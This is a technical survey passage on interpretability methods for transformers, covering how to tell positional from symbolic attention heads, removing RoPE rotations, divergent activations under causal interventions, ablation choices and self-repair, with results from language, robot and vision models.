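### Swapping content to classify heads

A third kind of experiment keeps the position numbers but rearranges the text assigned to them. For example, if two passages are swapped, a head's attention will stay at the same positions if it responds to position and move with the passages if it responds to content.

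Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned this into a definition. Let a(k, j) be the score that a fixed query gives to the key vector of token k when that vector is placed at position j. A head is positional on an input if a(k, j) depends only on j, and symbolic if it depends only on k.

A head can be both only if it gives every token the same score. To see why, pick two tokens j and k at random. The variance of the head's actual scores is half the average of (a(j, j) − a(k, k))². Going from the first score to the second takes two steps, replacing the content and then moving it to its own position. Since (x + y)² is never more than 2x² + 2y²,

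variance ≤ average of (a(j, j) − a(k, j))² + average of (a(k, j) − a(k, k))².

The first average is zero for a positional head, and the second is zero for a symbolic head. If both averages are zero, the variance is also zero.

Attention heads are rarely purely positional or purely symbolic, so Urrutia and colleagues score each head on both. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a list of 256 sentences, such as "Alice likes the color Red," followed by a question about one person. They then swapped two sentences and compared a head's average attention weights at those two positions before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the new pair of weights and the old pair, and the symbolic score is the same similarity with the old pair reversed. Swaps between sentences with very different weights count more.

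For example, if the two places have weights of 0.08 and 0.02 before the swap and 0.02 and 0.08 after it, the symbolic score is 1. The positional score is still 0.47, because attention weights are never negative and so two pairs of them always have some similarity. If both weights start at 0.05 and don't change, both scores are 1. The cosine also ignores the overall amount of attention, so the positional score is 1 even if the weights fall from 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.008 and 0.002. The scores are therefore best read together, alongside the weights.

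In Gemma 2 2B, heads in early layers were mostly positional, and heads in later layers were more symbolic. The same head could also score differently depending on where the answer was in the list, so the label describes a head only on a particular input.

Urrutia and colleagues also scored each rotation plane as if it were a separate head. Slow planes were mostly symbolic and moderately fast ones positional, which agrees with Barbero and colleagues' measurements of vector lengths. This is partly expected, since the slowest planes barely turn over the length of the prompt. The fastest planes scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues interpret as uniform attention. Averaging over sentences may contribute to these high scores. The fastest plane completes a turn in a little over six tokens, roughly the length of one of these sentences, so its peaks and troughs would largely cancel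 within each average.

### Permuting the text or the recorded vectors

The definition of a positional head involves hypothetically moving a key vector that the model has already computed to another position. A researcher could calculate this offline from saved queries and keys. For Gemma, however, Urrutia and colleagues created new inputs by swapping sentences in the prompt, so the change also affected every layer below the head.

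The two methods can disagree. Suppose a first layer writes each token's place in the list into its residual stream vector, and a NoPE head in the second layer attends to whichever vector is marked as third. If the researcher swaps recorded vectors, the attention follows the vector marked as third, and the head counts as symbolic. If the researcher swaps the text instead, the first layer numbers the tokens again, the attention stays on the third place, and the head counts as positional. The results differ because swapping text tests the layers below the head as well as the head's own formula. A high positional score from swapped text therefore doesn't prove that the head uses its rotation.

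Swapping text has the advantage that the model computes every vector in the ordinary way, provided the new text is still normal. The Gemma experiment meets this condition because its sentences can come in any order and each stays intact. A list of 256 people and their favorite colors is unusual text, but the swap doesn't make it more unusual.

This is less clear for the follow-up by Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. They trained a small twelve-layer RoPE model, with one head per layer, on two kinds of puzzle. In the number puzzle, each number is how many places to jump back, and the jumps continue until one lands on a letter. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of letters, and the second letter matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. Early in training, the positional and symbolic scores were both high because attention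 was nearly uniform. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle needed both types of head, while the letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads.

These scores come from swapping single tokens, which can break a puzzle. If the text is "A B 1 2" and the model starts from the last number, it jumps back two places to B. Swapping B and 2 gives "A 2 1 B", which ends in a letter and so has no starting number. Even if the final token stays fixed, swapping a letter with a number along the path can leave the next jump without a valid target. All the training puzzles had a single well-defined path, so the model was never trained on such inputs. The weighting makes this worse, since it favors swaps involving strongly attended tokens, which are often on the path. A head's attention might then change because the puzzle no longer makes sense.

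In the number puzzle, the researcher could avoid this by swapping letters only with other letters. The path would stay valid, and a positional head should keep attending to the same position even though the correct answer changes.

The follow-up also has evidence that doesn't depend on swaps. The model trained on letter puzzles stayed above 90% accuracy on sequences of up to 850 tokens, about 50 times the training length, while the one trained on number puzzles barely worked on longer sequences. Urrutia and colleagues had predicted this from the geometry of RoPE. To attend to the token a given number of places back, a head with a single rotation plane must score that position above all others. If the highest possible score is 1, that position's lead over the runner-up can't exceed 2π²/n² in a text of n tokens, which is about 0.002 at n = 100. A head that matches letters can use a slowly rotating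 plane, or none, and keep a much larger lead.

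## When an altered activation leaves the range the model was trained on

Removing the rotation from a running model is more likely than changing position numbers or swapping text to push activations outside the range the model was trained on. Without the rotation, every key is scored as if it were at offset zero, and all later layers receive the altered result. Overwriting any activation carries the same risk, and most of the evidence about it comes from interventions other than removing RoPE.

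### Measuring how far an activation has moved

The natural distribution consists of the activations that the unmodified model produces on inputs like its training data. An activation that doesn't fit this distribution is out of distribution. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such activations "divergent". A combination can be out of distribution even when each part looks ordinary. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) notes that after an ablation, the model may hold a set of activations that no input could produce.

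The simplest measure is the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one on record. It treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some than along others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose an activation has two entries with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the two entries usually rise and fall together.

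This distance grows with the number of entries. For normally distributed activations with d entries, D² averages d, so a typical activation with 4,096 entries has a D of about 64. The researcher therefore has to base any cutoff on the distances of natural activations. The researcher also needs more recordings than entries, or Σ has no inverse.

The earth mover's distance compares two sets of activations. If each set is pictured as a pile of earth, it is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. For example, if the natural activations lie at 0 and 4 on a line and an intervention moves them both to 2, the earth mover's distance is 2. The Mahalanobis distance of each altered activation is zero, because 2 is the natural mean. Two random samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the earth mover's distance between two such samples is needed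 as a baseline.

### How easily interventions cause divergence

Even an intervention that uses only natural values can produce an unnatural activation. In an example by Grant and colleagues, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but copying the first entry of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of √2·r from the origin.

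In this example, if both points are drawn at random from the disc, only about 9.5% of swaps produce a mixture outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes prevents this completely, because in a box any value of one entry can occur with any value of the others.

They also measured divergence for three common methods in language models.

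- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. They applied it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 100 contexts at four token positions and averaged the result over all layers.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation from a few learned directions. They compared 2,000 rebuilt activations from layer 25 of the same model with the originals.
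- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace that seems to hold one variable, then swaps the contents of that subspace between two runs. They tested 1,000 swaps in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grant and colleagues found that the earth mover's distance exceeded the natural baseline for all three methods, even though such methods can change a model's answers very accurately. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because the divergence may not affect what a researcher wants to know.

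### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless to a computation if it doesn't change the output. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation, including the rest of the network. They use "behavioral null-space" for the directions that don't affect a computation's output.

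Pernicious divergence activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of input, and the intervention adds the mean difference between the classes to each class B input.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
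| Class A, kind 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, kind 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, kind 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, kind 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both class B inputs into class A. For kind 1, however, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. This mechanism differs from the network's normal one, even though the result seems to confirm a hypothesis about how the network normally works.

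To confirm that divergence caused the flip, Grant and colleagues moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, and the score fell to zero. This check is weaker than it looks, because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. The nearest mixture is the plain average of the two class A inputs, and it scores zero although each input alone scores above zero.

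Some of the damage may appear only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third class, C, the network still classified the patched input as A as long as the signal was below 0.75. At 0.8 the network classified it as C, which it would not do with any unpatched input at that signal level. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this.

Whether divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. An unusual pathway may not matter if the claim is only that changing a subspace is enough to control the answer, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that the model normally uses that subspace. The same applies to rotation. Running a model without RoPE is a fair test of whether the model still works without it, even if the model's internal activations are unusual. But the result is evidence of what the rotation did in the intact model only to the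 extent that later layers responded normally.

### A benchmark with planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B.

1. They chose a direction in the input of a later feed-forward layer and recorded the highest value along it over all benchmark prompts.
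2. They added a unit that becomes active only somewhat above that value. The unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt, so the model behaves as before.
3. They connected the unit to the output so that, when active, it pushes the model toward some answer. Each test used 24 such units.
4. They ran every intervention with the units on and with them off. If it gave the expected answer only with the units on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

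The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Some planted pathways used new units or pushed existing neurons outside their usual range. In the hardest version, a pathway spread its effect over 128 existing neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unusual.

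Liu and Chen then tested whether various detectors could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from other successes. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across models and tasks, where 0.5 is chance level.

| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons | Pathway visible only in combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
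| Hidden-pathway contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations toward natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

An altered activation's distance from the training range, measured at the point of intervention, is a poor guide to whether the intervention's success is genuine, and often leads to the wrong conclusion. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking alteration change the model's decision, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

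Their own detector, hidden-pathway contribution, measures effects in the later layers instead. It repeats the intervention while keeping each later feed-forward neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much the model's preference for that answer falls. The drop is divided by a typical natural preference, so if the preference falls from 4 to 1 and a typical natural preference is 3, the contribution is (4 − 1)/3 = 1.

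The detector's high scores on the easier pathways partly follow from its design, because holding neurons within their range nearly switches those pathways off. Liu and Chen treat these cases as a sanity check and the combinations as the real test. The detector also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, which is a serious limitation for work on RoPE because removing the rotation changes attention first, and at every token.

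Optimized interventions are especially prone to this problem. When DAS was trained on models with the more visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural later activations cut that share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues reduce divergence in a similar way, by training DAS to produce activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. Neither remedy applies directly to switching off a rotation, which has nothing to train. But switching off a rotation also has less opportunity to exploit a hidden pathway, because it isn't optimized to produce the desired answer.

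### A tool that flags patched activations

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of its tools attaches a warning to patching results. It first records each component's output on ordinary inputs to estimate a mean and covariance, then applies these rules:

- If the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation is above 2, the tool flags it as divergent.
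- If the flagged patch changes the result by less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers, the tool labels it harmless. Otherwise it labels it pernicious.
- The reliability score is 1 minus the share of components labelled pernicious, and the tool warns about any run below 0.7.

With 64 components, 20 pernicious labels are enough for a warning.

The default cutoff of 2 looks much too low. The models in the paper have activations with 4,096 entries, and the printed formula gives an ordinary activation a distance of about 64, so the tool would flag nearly everything. The 10% rule could label the most important components pernicious, because patching a component that the model depends on also has a large effect. A small effect doesn't prove harmlessness either, as the context-dependent example showed. The tool is useful for finding effects to examine more closely, but its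 labels don't establish what caused them.

### What to put in a component's place

The usual replacements for a removed component's output are zeros (zero ablation), its average output (mean ablation) and its output on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation). They differ in how unnatural they make the new state, and Nadaf describes zero ablation as "OOD by construction" (OOD means out of distribution). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a fourth option, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that least damages the model's predictions.

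The component's mean output μ and total variance V determine how far, on average, each method moves the component. The last column gives Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John." For the median component, the column shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method.

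| Replacement | Average squared distance moved | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | V + ‖μ‖² | 11.1% |
| Mean | V | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 2V | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant a* | V + ‖a* − μ‖² | 100% |

Zero ablation moves the component farther than resampling does whenever ‖μ‖² is larger than V. Mean ablation moves it the least of any constant replacement, but the optimal constant does only about a third as much damage, so distance alone doesn't determine the damage.

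Li and Janson explain the gap by separating two effects of an ablation. Deletion removes the information the component computed about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. All four methods delete all of that information, because none of the replacements depends on the input. Any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must therefore come from spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation.

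A weakness of optimal ablation is that its constant can be far from the component's natural outputs. The constant could reduce the damage by activating an unusual pathway, as optimized interventions did in Liu and Chen's benchmark. Optimal ablation therefore gives a good estimate of how well the model could do without the component, but doesn't necessarily show how the model normally works.

Other results count against zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for small subnetworks that can do one task, and had to keep more components when it replaced the others with zeros instead of their mean values. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M and measured the change in the size of the residual stream on the tokens where the head mattered most. The stream shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation,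 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resampling.

Switching off a head's rotation differs from these four methods because the head still outputs a weighted average of the same values, so its output still depends on the input. But the result may be similar for some heads. If a head normally copies one of 100 unrelated values of equal length and now averages them all, its output is about a tenth as long and close to the average value in the text. A drop in performance would then reflect both the loss of the copied information and any disruption that the averaged output causes.

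### When later layers hide the damage

Removing a component from a model can also have little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is removed, another often compensates, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for single heads. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token, excluding its effects through later layers. If the direct effect is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the token's score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

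Normalization causes part of this compensation. Before predicting a token, the model divides the residual stream by its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. For example, if a token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the amplification is 2%, the new score is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

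Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Self-repair varies a lot from token to token and sometimes overshoots, so that the model does better without the head. A fixed factor therefore can't correct for it. If removing the rotation from one head hurts the model only slightly, that doesn't show that the head had no use for it. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalization factor at its original value during the ablation, which removes one source of self-repair. They also report anecdotally that heads attending to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. If that holds up, ablation may be more reliable for some of the heads that depend most on rotation.

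Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) describe a more general difficulty in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The measured effect of patching a component includes its interactions with other components, so it depends on their state. If two heads write the same information and either is enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant when tested separately. The paper reports that in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, such interactions hid some components and made others look more important than they were.

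### How much divergence models tolerate

Models often still work well when their activations are altered. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The middle layers tolerated both changes, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) reports that the models kept 72% to 95% of their predictions when a middle layer was missing or out of order.

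Direct evidence also suggests that ordinary interventions rarely depend on hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen applied full patches, mean-difference patches and DAS to their four models without any planted units, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important directions, for which the figure was about 30% on the "is" or "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B. In models with planted pathways, however, the same test missed at least 97% of the cases where only the combination of neuron values was unusual, so the low figures are little evidence about whether interventions use pathways of that kind.

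Tolerance may also end abruptly. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved activations gradually from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed within a region, then changed sharply at a boundary. This suggests that the effect of a small change can't be scaled up to predict the effect of a large one. Garg and Beck saw a related pattern when they damaged the input text instead of the activations. They predicted the effect of the damage by assuming that the output changes linearly. At a quarter of the full change, the prediction error was about twice as large when the model failed to recover as when it recovered. At the full change, it was about four times as large.

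The direction of a change matters as well as its size. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that moving activations along a straight line often produced predictions far from the intended ones, while following the curved path of natural activations kept predictions much closer. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), models could identify which of two sentences had disturbed activations, possibly by tracking how far those activations were from natural ones.

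Comparing an intervention with an equally large disturbance elsewhere may be the best way to show that divergence doesn't explain its effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used three kinds of intervention in Gemma 3, and all of them kept the cosine similarity between altered and original activations above 0.99. But 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so an activation above 0.99 could still be unusual. The paper's stronger evidence is that activations moved about equally far at several token positions, but only the change at one position had the expected effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would have produced effects at the other positions too.

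A study of rotation could use the same kind of control by adding a random change to a head's output, equal in size to the change caused by removing RoPE. If both changes reduce accuracy equally, the drop in accuracy is not evidence that the head needed positional information.

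## Removing the rotation in one layer, in earlier layers or in every layer

A researcher can remove RoPE's rotation from a running model in the layer being measured, in the layers below it, or in both. Studies differ mainly in this choice, which largely determines what their results mean.

### How one missing rotation reaches the next layer

Suppose the rotation is off in one attention layer of a language model and on everywhere else. The change then spreads as follows.

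1. The layer computes the same queries and keys as before, because nothing below it has changed. But it now scores every key as if it were at offset zero.
2. Softmax turns the new scores into new attention weights. The values are the same, but each head mixes them in different proportions.
3. The output matrix writes the new mixture into the residual stream. The feed-forward layer that follows reads the altered stream and adds a change of its own.
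4. The next attention layer multiplies the altered stream by its W_Q, W_K and W_V. Its queries, keys and values all change, although RoPE never acts on values directly.
5. That layer rotates its altered queries and keys in the usual way, and its output carries the change further up.

In the toy head described earlier, the last token's attention was 77.5% on itself, 21.1% on the token before it and 1.4% on the first token. Removing the rotation changed this to a third on each. Suppose the last token has the value 1 and the other two have 0. The head then writes 0.775 into the stream with the rotation and 0.333 without it. A head in the next layer multiplies this number by 6 to get its query and compares it with two keys, 1 and 0. With the rotation in the first head, the scores are 4.65 and 0, so the first key gets 99% of the second head's attention. Without it, the scores are 2 and 0, and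 the first key gets 88%, even though the second head itself is unchanged.

In a causal model, removing the rotation does not change the first token's pre-rotation key at any layer, because that token attends only to itself with or without the rotation. This provides a way to test the code. If the first token's pre-rotation key at layer 20 differs between the two runs by more than rounding error, the edit has changed something besides the rotation.

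A disturbance in one layer can shrink in later layers. *Chaos in reason* found that a small disturbance grows rapidly in the first few layers, levels off in the middle of the network and shrinks in the last layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the stream became more like the undisturbed one over the following layers, while the part along the added direction decayed exponentially. But both papers studied a single disturbance. Removing the rotation in twenty layers introduces a new change at each layer, on top of whatever remains of the earlier changes.

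### One head or one layer at a time

The narrowest removals affect a single head. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) removes only part of the rotation. In each plane, the score at offset r is the sum of a cos(rθ) term and a sin(rθ) term, and the paper drops the sine term. The cosine term is the same at r and −r, so the head can no longer distinguish a key r places back from one r places ahead.

For the idealized previous-token head, the original score in each plane is proportional to

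cos((r − 1)θ) = cos(rθ) cos(θ) + sin(rθ) sin(θ),

which is largest at r = 1. Without the second term it is cos(rθ) cos(θ), and the sum over planes is largest at r = 0. The head then favors the current token, whereas removing the whole rotation would make it spread its attention evenly.

The paper tested this edit on the heads of three RoPE models and measured the loss on induction, where the model has to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. In each model, the most damaging edit was to one of the two heads that attended most strongly to the previous token.

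| Model | Induction loss, intact | After editing the head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Induction usually takes two heads. One copies information about the previous token into each token's stream, and a head in a later layer uses that information to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If these models work this way, the loss rises because the later head receives the wrong keys. The effect on later layers is then part of what the researcher wants to measure, since the first head normally contributes to induction by passing information to them. Freezing every later layer in its normal state would hide this effect completely.

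Liu, Kong and Liu (2026), in *Where Position Matters*, removed the rotation from one whole layer at a time, for all 136 layers of four pretrained language models, and measured the change in loss on 500 texts. The table gives the share of the total increase in loss that came from each end of the network, counting only layers where removing the rotation raised the loss.

| Model | First quarter of the layers | Last quarter |
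|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.79% | 0.75% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 79.57% | 6.74% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 79.16% | 5.74% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.42% | 24.57% |

This could mean that early layers use the rotation most, or that a change made early has more layers in which to grow. The second explanation can't be sufficient, because growth alone would produce a fairly smooth decline with depth. In LLaMA-2-7B, the second layer alone accounts for 40.73% of the total, and Liu and colleagues found large differences between such peaks and neighboring layers. The random-change control described earlier would show how much of each peak is specific to the rotation.

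The loss increases from single-layer removals also can't be added up to predict the effect of removing the rotation from several layers. Liu and colleagues define a residual as the loss increase from changing several layers together minus the sum of the increases from changing each one alone. Suppose that removing the rotation from either layer A or layer B alone raises the loss by 0.1, and removing it from both raises the loss by 0.5. The residual is 0.3, which would suggest that each layer can partly compensate when the other is changed.

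The rotation can also be removed partially. *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) masks two neighbouring frequency groups at a time. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of self-repair, treats deletion as one dose among many and marks which doses stay within the natural range. A similar scale for RoPE would multiply every position by a factor λ between 1 and 0. At λ = 1 the model is intact, at λ = 0 the rotation is gone, and in between all distances shrink in proportion to λ. If a measurement changed gradually as λ fell to 0.2 and then jumped, the result at λ = 0 would be weak evidence of what the rotation does at ordinary distances.

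### A robot policy with the rotation off at one layer or below it

In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a layer's own rotation from that of the rotations in earlier layers. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Its 18-layer action module plans 50 successive actions at once. Each action is a token, and all 50 start as random noise that the model turns into a movement over ten steps. The action tokens can attend to one another in both directions and to a prefix containing the images and the instruction.

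The first and last action tokens often receive extra attention. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues measured what share of the attention among action tokens goes to these two, leaving out queries at or next to the token being measured. If attention were even, the share would be 2/50, or 0.040.

The first experiment kept the pre-rotation queries and keys fixed and recomputed one layer's scores in three ways: with the normal rotation, with no rotation, and with all positions shifted cyclically by 25. The shift gives the two end positions to tokens 24 and 25, in the middle of the sequence. The table gives averages over 2,013 action sequences from five simulated household tasks.

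| Layer and noise level | Normal rotation | No rotation | Shifted: original end tokens | Shifted: tokens now at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, high | 0.072 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.070 |
| Layer 0, mid | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| Layer 12, high | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| Layer 12, mid | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.061 |
| Layer 12, last step | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.049 |

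At layer 0, the excess disappears without the rotation and follows the extreme positions when they move to other tokens, so the rotation in that layer is its direct cause. At layer 12 with mid noise, removing that layer's rotation barely changes the share, from 0.157 to 0.154. RoPE could still contribute to the excess at layer 12 through the rotation in earlier layers, which this test leaves in place.

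Zheng and colleagues then ran the model with the rotation off in layers 0 to 11 and recomputed the scores at layer 12. The share without layer 12's rotation fell to about 0.040. They also measured all four combinations at mid noise on a separate sample of 2,134 sequences.

| | Layer 12 rotation on | Layer 12 rotation off |
|---|---|---|
| **Rotation on in layers 0–11** | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| **Rotation off in layers 0–11** | 0.068 | 0.041 |

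By layer 12, the earlier layers have already built position into the queries and keys, which produce the excess without any further rotation. Layer 12's own rotation contributes nothing when the earlier rotations are on but raises the share by 0.027 when they are off, so the two effects are not additive. Layer 16's rotation reduces the excess. Removing it at mid noise raised the share from 0.073 to 0.186.

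Turning off the rotations in twelve layers is a drastic edit, and it might flatten attention by damaging the vectors that reach layer 12 rather than by removing position information. As a control, Zheng and colleagues removed the earlier rotations from only two action tokens, either the two at the ends or two in the middle, and measured how much the pre-rotation queries and keys at layer 12 changed. The table gives the results at mid noise.

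| Earlier rotations removed from | Change in layer 12 queries and keys | Share of attention on the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | 0 | 0.164 |
| Tokens 24 and 25 | 0.129 | 0.154 |
| Tokens 0 and 49 | 0.170 | 0.080 |
| All action tokens | 0.550 | 0.040 |

Editing the middle tokens disturbed layer 12 about three quarters as much as editing the end tokens, but lowered the share by only 0.010, compared with 0.084. If general damage caused the drop, the two edits should have had much more similar effects, so the size of the drop depends on which tokens lose their rotation.

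A token with no rotation is equivalent to a token at position 0, so these two edits move the two chosen tokens before the images and the instruction rather than removing their position. The other action tokens keep their positions after the whole prefix. The edits still test whether the end tokens attract attention because of their places in the sequence, but they aren't a small-scale version of removing every rotation.

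The full removal causes a disturbance more than three times as large as either two-token edit does, so the control doesn't apply to it directly, but a symmetry argument does, at least at high noise. The action tokens have no causal mask and start as random noise. If the noise is independent for each token, then without rotations on the action tokens nothing distinguishes token 0 from token 25, and the average share for any two tokens must be 0.040, however badly the edit damaged the model. The rotations of the action tokens are therefore the original source of the excess. This agrees with another of the paper's tests, in which removing the earlier rotations only from the prefix left the share at 0.154 at mid noise.

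This explanation fits less well at the last denoising step, where removing all the earlier rotations leaves a share of about 0.06, and removing them from the end tokens alone raises the share from 0.112 to 0.146. By then the tokens encode a nearly finished movement, whose beginning and end differ in content. Layers 12 to 17 also still apply the rotation, so they can add order information to the actions at each step, and the next step takes those actions as input. This may be why some of the excess remains.

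The extra attention was traced to RoPE, but the robot may not need it. Across 250 attempts at the tasks, blocking attention to the two end tokens or setting their values to zero changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

### When later layers put position back

The robot study shows that a layer can still carry position information from earlier layers when its own rotation is removed. Layers with rotation on can also restore position information that the layers below them lacked.

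*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) tests this in four RoPE vision transformers with 12 blocks each. A block is an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it. The models divide an image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. In each head, half of the rotation planes rotate according to the patch's row and half according to its column, so a researcher can remove the rotation for one axis and keep it for the other.

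To separate position from content, Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches of each image before the first block and trained probes to predict the row and column where each patch ended up. Random guessing is right 7.1% of the time. The table gives the probes' accuracy at block 4 for naver ViT-B, a model trained to classify photographs, and for DINOv3.

| Rotations removed in every block | naver ViT-B: row | naver ViT-B: column | DINOv3: row | DINOv3: column |
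|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 62.6% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| Row planes | 7.8% | 63.4% | 8.2% | 70.3% |
| Column planes | 71.7% | 7.8% | 81.7% | 8.3% |
| 16 random planes | 40.5% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 85.0% |

Probes fall to chance level because of symmetry. These models have no causal mask, so without rotation in the row planes, a patch's row doesn't affect the computation, and no probe could recover it from shuffled content. These results mainly confirm that the code removes what it should. Probes can still recover the other axis nearly as well as before, which is more informative, though DINOv3 loses 7 points on columns without the row rotation.

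With the rotations on, the probes can recover absolute rows and columns even though RoPE encodes only the offsets between patches. The edge of the image seems to be the reference point, since a patch in the top row has no neighbors above it. At block 4, the probes were right for 95% to 100% of patches at the border but only 14% to 56% of those in the center.

Mannes and colleagues also removed all rotations from blocks 0 to 5 and restored them from block 6 on. They used a score that is high when patches close together in the grid have similar vectors. By block 11, the four models had recovered to between 0.50 and 0.71, on a scale where 0 is a model with no rotations and 1 is the intact model. The table shows how the score depends on which blocks lose their rotations.

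| Blocks without rotation | naver ViT-B | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

The last row shows that DINOv3 builds most of its spatial structure early and keeps it, while naver ViT-B depends more on its later blocks.

This rebuilding differs from the self-repair described earlier. In *The Hydra Effect*, one later attention layer increases its contribution after an ablation, while the other attention layers hardly change. In a RoPE model, every block normally rotates its queries and keys, so position enters again as soon as the rotations are back on, without any layer having to react to the loss. Models with APE have no second source of position information. When Mannes and colleagues removed the position features from four APE models at block 2, the spatial structure stayed low in every later block. In one of these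 models, a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position fell from 21.5% at block 2 to 3.2% at block 11.

A researcher who wants position-free activations at a late layer of a RoPE model has to remove the rotation from every layer below it.

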